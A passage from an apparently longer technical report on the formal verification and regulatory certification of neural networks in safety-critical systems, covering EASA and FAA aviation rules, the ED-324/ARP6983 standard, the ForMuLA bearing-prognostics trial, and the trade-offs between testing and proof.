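More automation can also leave the user with less control. Ten people wanted more of it, but nine described automatic verifiers as black boxes. When a proof fails, the mistake may be in the program, the specification or the solver, and the user often can't tell which. Sixteen worried about speed, and one found it unbearable to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback. The checks of the aircraft networks took up to five and a half hours. A long wait matters less when a check runs once after training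 than when it runs after every edit, but an engineer whose network fails still needs to know what to change.

Seventeen of the 30 interviewees develop some of the tools they use, so the group may be more favourable to verification than engineers in general. The interviews also concern proofs about software, whereas a team with a neural-network controller needs people who understand the plant and people who understand training, so it could face a worse shortage of skills. Much of the evidence about networks comes from aviation, where companies have to agree with an authority on what counts as proof of safety.

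### Why the usual evidence fails

For conventional aircraft software, engineers write requirements, link each piece of code to a requirement and test until the tests have run all the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why neither the linking nor the coverage testing works for a neural network. Engineers can't link weights to requirements because no weight corresponds to a requirement. Test coverage is meaningless because every input passes through every neuron. For the car in the crosswind, one test with both sensor readings at zero would give 100% coverage without revealing anything about how the network handles readings near the edge of the road.

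The amount of evidence depends on what a failure could do. Aviation uses design assurance levels, and the four that matter here run from A to D:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | First edition of the joint standard for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | excluded |
| B | hazardous | excluded |
| C | major | covered |
| D | minor | covered |

### Europe's rules and their timetable

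The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its approach on *learning assurance*. A company has to show that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the network meets its requirements, and that it behaves well on inputs that were not in its training data. Conventional development is often drawn as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and checking the result.

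Several of its objectives are close to what a network verifier computes. One requires numerical bounds on how well the network generalises to new inputs. Another requires evidence that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade its behaviour, and the rounding errors discussed earlier would matter here. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable way to meet such objectives, alongside monitors and automatic test generation. A company may therefore offer a proof but isn't required to.

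EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says responds to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. It includes supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, but excludes reinforcement learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the date for a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

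According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by 10 September 2026 comments on the first proposal had closed, EASA had not yet responded to them, and the second proposal was still to come. In June, EASA had also released draft guidance that extends its framework to more autonomous systems and, according to EASA, to reinforcement learning.

Excluding reinforcement learning affects many of the controllers that researchers have verified, including the networks that steered Ivanov and colleagues' racing car. A company could use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate one trained by reinforcement learning, but a regulator might still ask where the examples came from.

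### The American approach and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works project by project instead of writing general rules first. Its first agreed example is a small network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm. The company described the network, its operating conditions and its training, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved a document explaining how such evidence can show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues list no formal proof among the evidence.

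A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies' *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the publication date. In late October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

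The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards. It goes only up to level C because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. It would not cover a network that directly flies an airliner, where an error could cause a crash.

EASA worries that the draft standard will come too late for its own rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished network. It wants companies to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the network's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The FAA's position seems more favourable to formal verification, because a proof concerns the finished network, regardless of how it was developed. But a worst-case proof wouldn't cover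 expected error, which is a statistical quantity.

If the two authorities don't agree, companies will have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the extra cost could rule out machine learning altogether.

### Turning a proof into evidence

In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins describes a method it developed for using proofs to address the demand for generalisation bounds. The method splits a network's input space into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region.

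For example, suppose a network should compute *x²* for *x* between 0 and 1. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the correct answer lies between 0.16 and 0.25. If a verifier proves that the network's output there stays between 0.15 and 0.26, the error is at most 0.1. Between 0.4 and 0.41, the correct answer varies by less than 0.01, so a proof with the same 0.01 margins would limit the error to about 0.02. Unlike a test, the proof covers every point between the training examples. But dividing each of five inputs into 100 intervals would give 10 billion regions, so the method suits functions with few inputs and varies the size of the regions.

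The company may also have to qualify its tools, which means giving the authority evidence that they are reliable enough for their role. In conventional avionics, qualification is required when a tool replaces or reduces a required check and nobody verifies its output. The same principle would presumably apply to a network verifier whose "safe" verdicts replaced tests. Qualifying large research software that changes every year would be difficult, especially given the bugs that SoundnessBench exposed.

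Qualifying a small proof checker is cheaper than qualifying the verifier. If the checker rechecks every proof, the company should not have to qualify the verifier and could update it freely. For the same reason, a language model that writes proofs for a theorem prover should not need qualification, though the prover would.

EASA treats training software similarly. A company has to qualify it only if it wants credit for the training process, for example by arguing that the process reliably produces safe networks. A company that trains a controller together with its certificate could avoid qualifying the training software by having separate software check the finished pair.

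Verifying a retrained network takes less work than certifying it, and a faster verifier would not reduce the certification work. Under EASA's guidance, even a change to the hardware or software that runs the network requires an analysis of which objectives the company must meet again. In Brat and colleagues' autopilot study, preparing the safety case took two and a half times as long as running the verifier.

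### ForMuLA, a trial with a regulator

ForMuLA, which EASA and Collins completed in April 2023, is the most direct test of formal methods as certification evidence for a neural network. Its network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, so that maintenance crews can replace it in time. It is a deep convolutional network, a type common in image processing, and its input is a window of recent measurements of the bearing's condition.

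Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how they checked it. Two of their requirements were:

- **Stability.** A small disturbance in the measurements may change the estimate only slightly. This differs from stability in control theory.
- **Monotonicity.** The estimate must respond sensibly when a measurement moves steadily in one direction. If vibration keeps growing, for example, the network shouldn't predict a longer life.

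Ideally, these properties would hold for every possible input, but the available tools could not verify that, so the researchers verified them only in a small region around each point in their test data. They wrote the conditions as linear constraints, which network verifiers accept. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which encloses all outputs for a region and can prove a property, with simulations that search for a violation.

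The gaps between the regions remain unverified. If an input ranges from 0 to 100, the test points are 5 apart, and each proof covers 1 unit on either side of its test point, the proofs cover 40% of the range. With ten such inputs and a complete grid of test points, they would cover about 0.01% of the input space. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to show how well the local results represent the whole input space.

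EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports evidence for several certification objectives, covering stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Statistical methods helped assess the data. EASA described some formal methods as an efficient means of compliance. The main weakness of the methods was scale, and the partners called for better tools for networks with many inputs. The project's verification problem also became a benchmark in the network-verifier contest.

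ForMuLA shows that a regulator will consider proofs about a network. It is much weaker evidence about controllers, because the bearing network only advises people on the ground. Its output never changes its next input, so the project didn't need a plant model or a closed-loop proof. EASA planned to feed the results into MLEAP, a research project on concrete ways to comply with learning assurance, which it had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. EASA has published MLEAP's final report.

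### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It adds to existing automotive safety standards and doesn't require formal proof. A broader standard, ISO/IEC 22440, is still a draft. According to slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Rules for qualifying AI tools would matter most for a language model that drafts specifications, since a theorem prover can't check the specifications.

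Medical regulators have planned further for retraining. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration, describing how the manufacturer will change an AI-based device and test the changes. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A fixed network contract would suit such a plan well, since the manufacturer could run the verifier after each retraining. For the vancomycin device, however, the contract only prevents overdoses, so the manufacturer would still need clinical evidence that the doses work.

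### Industrial trials

Companies have tried verification on networks closer to control. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a check of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away when another is flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Collins built a monitor for collision avoidance and tested it with a deliberately defective network.

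Daggitt and colleagues mention a less dangerous application, the cooling towers at CERN. Engineers there studied how to verify a network intended for the industrial computers that run the cooling plant. An unplanned shutdown would be costly for the laboratory, so a proof could pay for itself even where no lives are at risk.

These examples show that engineers outside universities can use the tools to find real faults, but not that a company has saved money or that an authority has accepted a proof in place of other evidence for a controller. Much of the aviation work involves Collins, which supplied the bearing problem, helped to write the ForMuLA report and built the cruising-altitude network. Companies without a similar research group may find the methods harder to adopt.

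### Will rules create demand for proofs?

*Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek et al., 2024) collects successful uses of formal methods in railways, the manufacture of lithography machines and cloud security. Since 2011, a supplement to the main standard for conventional aircraft software has allowed companies to use proofs as evidence. People who expect rules to create demand can argue that companies will adopt formal methods for neural networks too, once the authorities say which proofs they accept.

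*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues for statistical certification instead of formal verification, on the grounds that formal verification is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and requires access to the weights. The claim about size is too broad, as tools have since proved properties of networks with millions of parameters. Access is a more serious obstacle for a company whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

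Whether testing can provide enough evidence of safety depends on the failure rate that a system must achieve. After *n* hours of testing without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about *3/n* per hour. To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, they need 300,000 failure-free hours, which is feasible with a fast simulator. For catastrophic failures, rules for large aircraft use a figure of about one in a billion hours. Showing that would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, could finish in about four months, but the result would be only as good as the simulator's estimate of how often dangerous situations occur. Teuber and colleagues' Zeppelin passed its tests because dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare. In their systematic review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine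 learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa also consider testing alone insufficient.

If a network has few inputs, engineers can sometimes test every combination of their values. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers networks that must agree with an existing avoidance policy at every point of a grid, and notes that formal verification has so far addressed only selected properties. With five inputs and 40 values for each, the grid has about 100 million points, which a computer can check in minutes. If the aircraft rounds its measurements to the grid before passing them to the network, the network never receives an untested input.

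This is a strong argument against using a network verifier on the smallest networks. A proof about the physics is still necessary, because a network that perfectly copies an unsafe policy is also unsafe. Someone also has to show that the policy stays safe when the aircraft rounds its measurements, just as the crosswind proof had to allow for sensor error.

Monitors have a similar effect on demand. The monitor and fallback must meet the level of assurance otherwise required of the network, so a company that avoids proving anything about its network needs stronger evidence about these two smaller programs. Both are conventional software built around a formula, so the existing rules for formal methods apply to them. If proofs about physical systems took less effort, they would probably first come into regular use for monitors and fallbacks.

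Proofs about the networks themselves have weaker prospects under the present drafts. At level D, companies can satisfy the authority with tests. At levels A and B, where a proof would add most, the joint standard doesn't yet allow networks. In 2023, Cofer proposed allowing small networks with a few well-defined inputs even at level A, provided that the company justifies the absence of unintended behaviour, for example with formal methods. Current tools handle such networks best. If a later edition adopted this proposal, a proof could determine whether a company may use its network, and a few hours of computing would be a minor expense.
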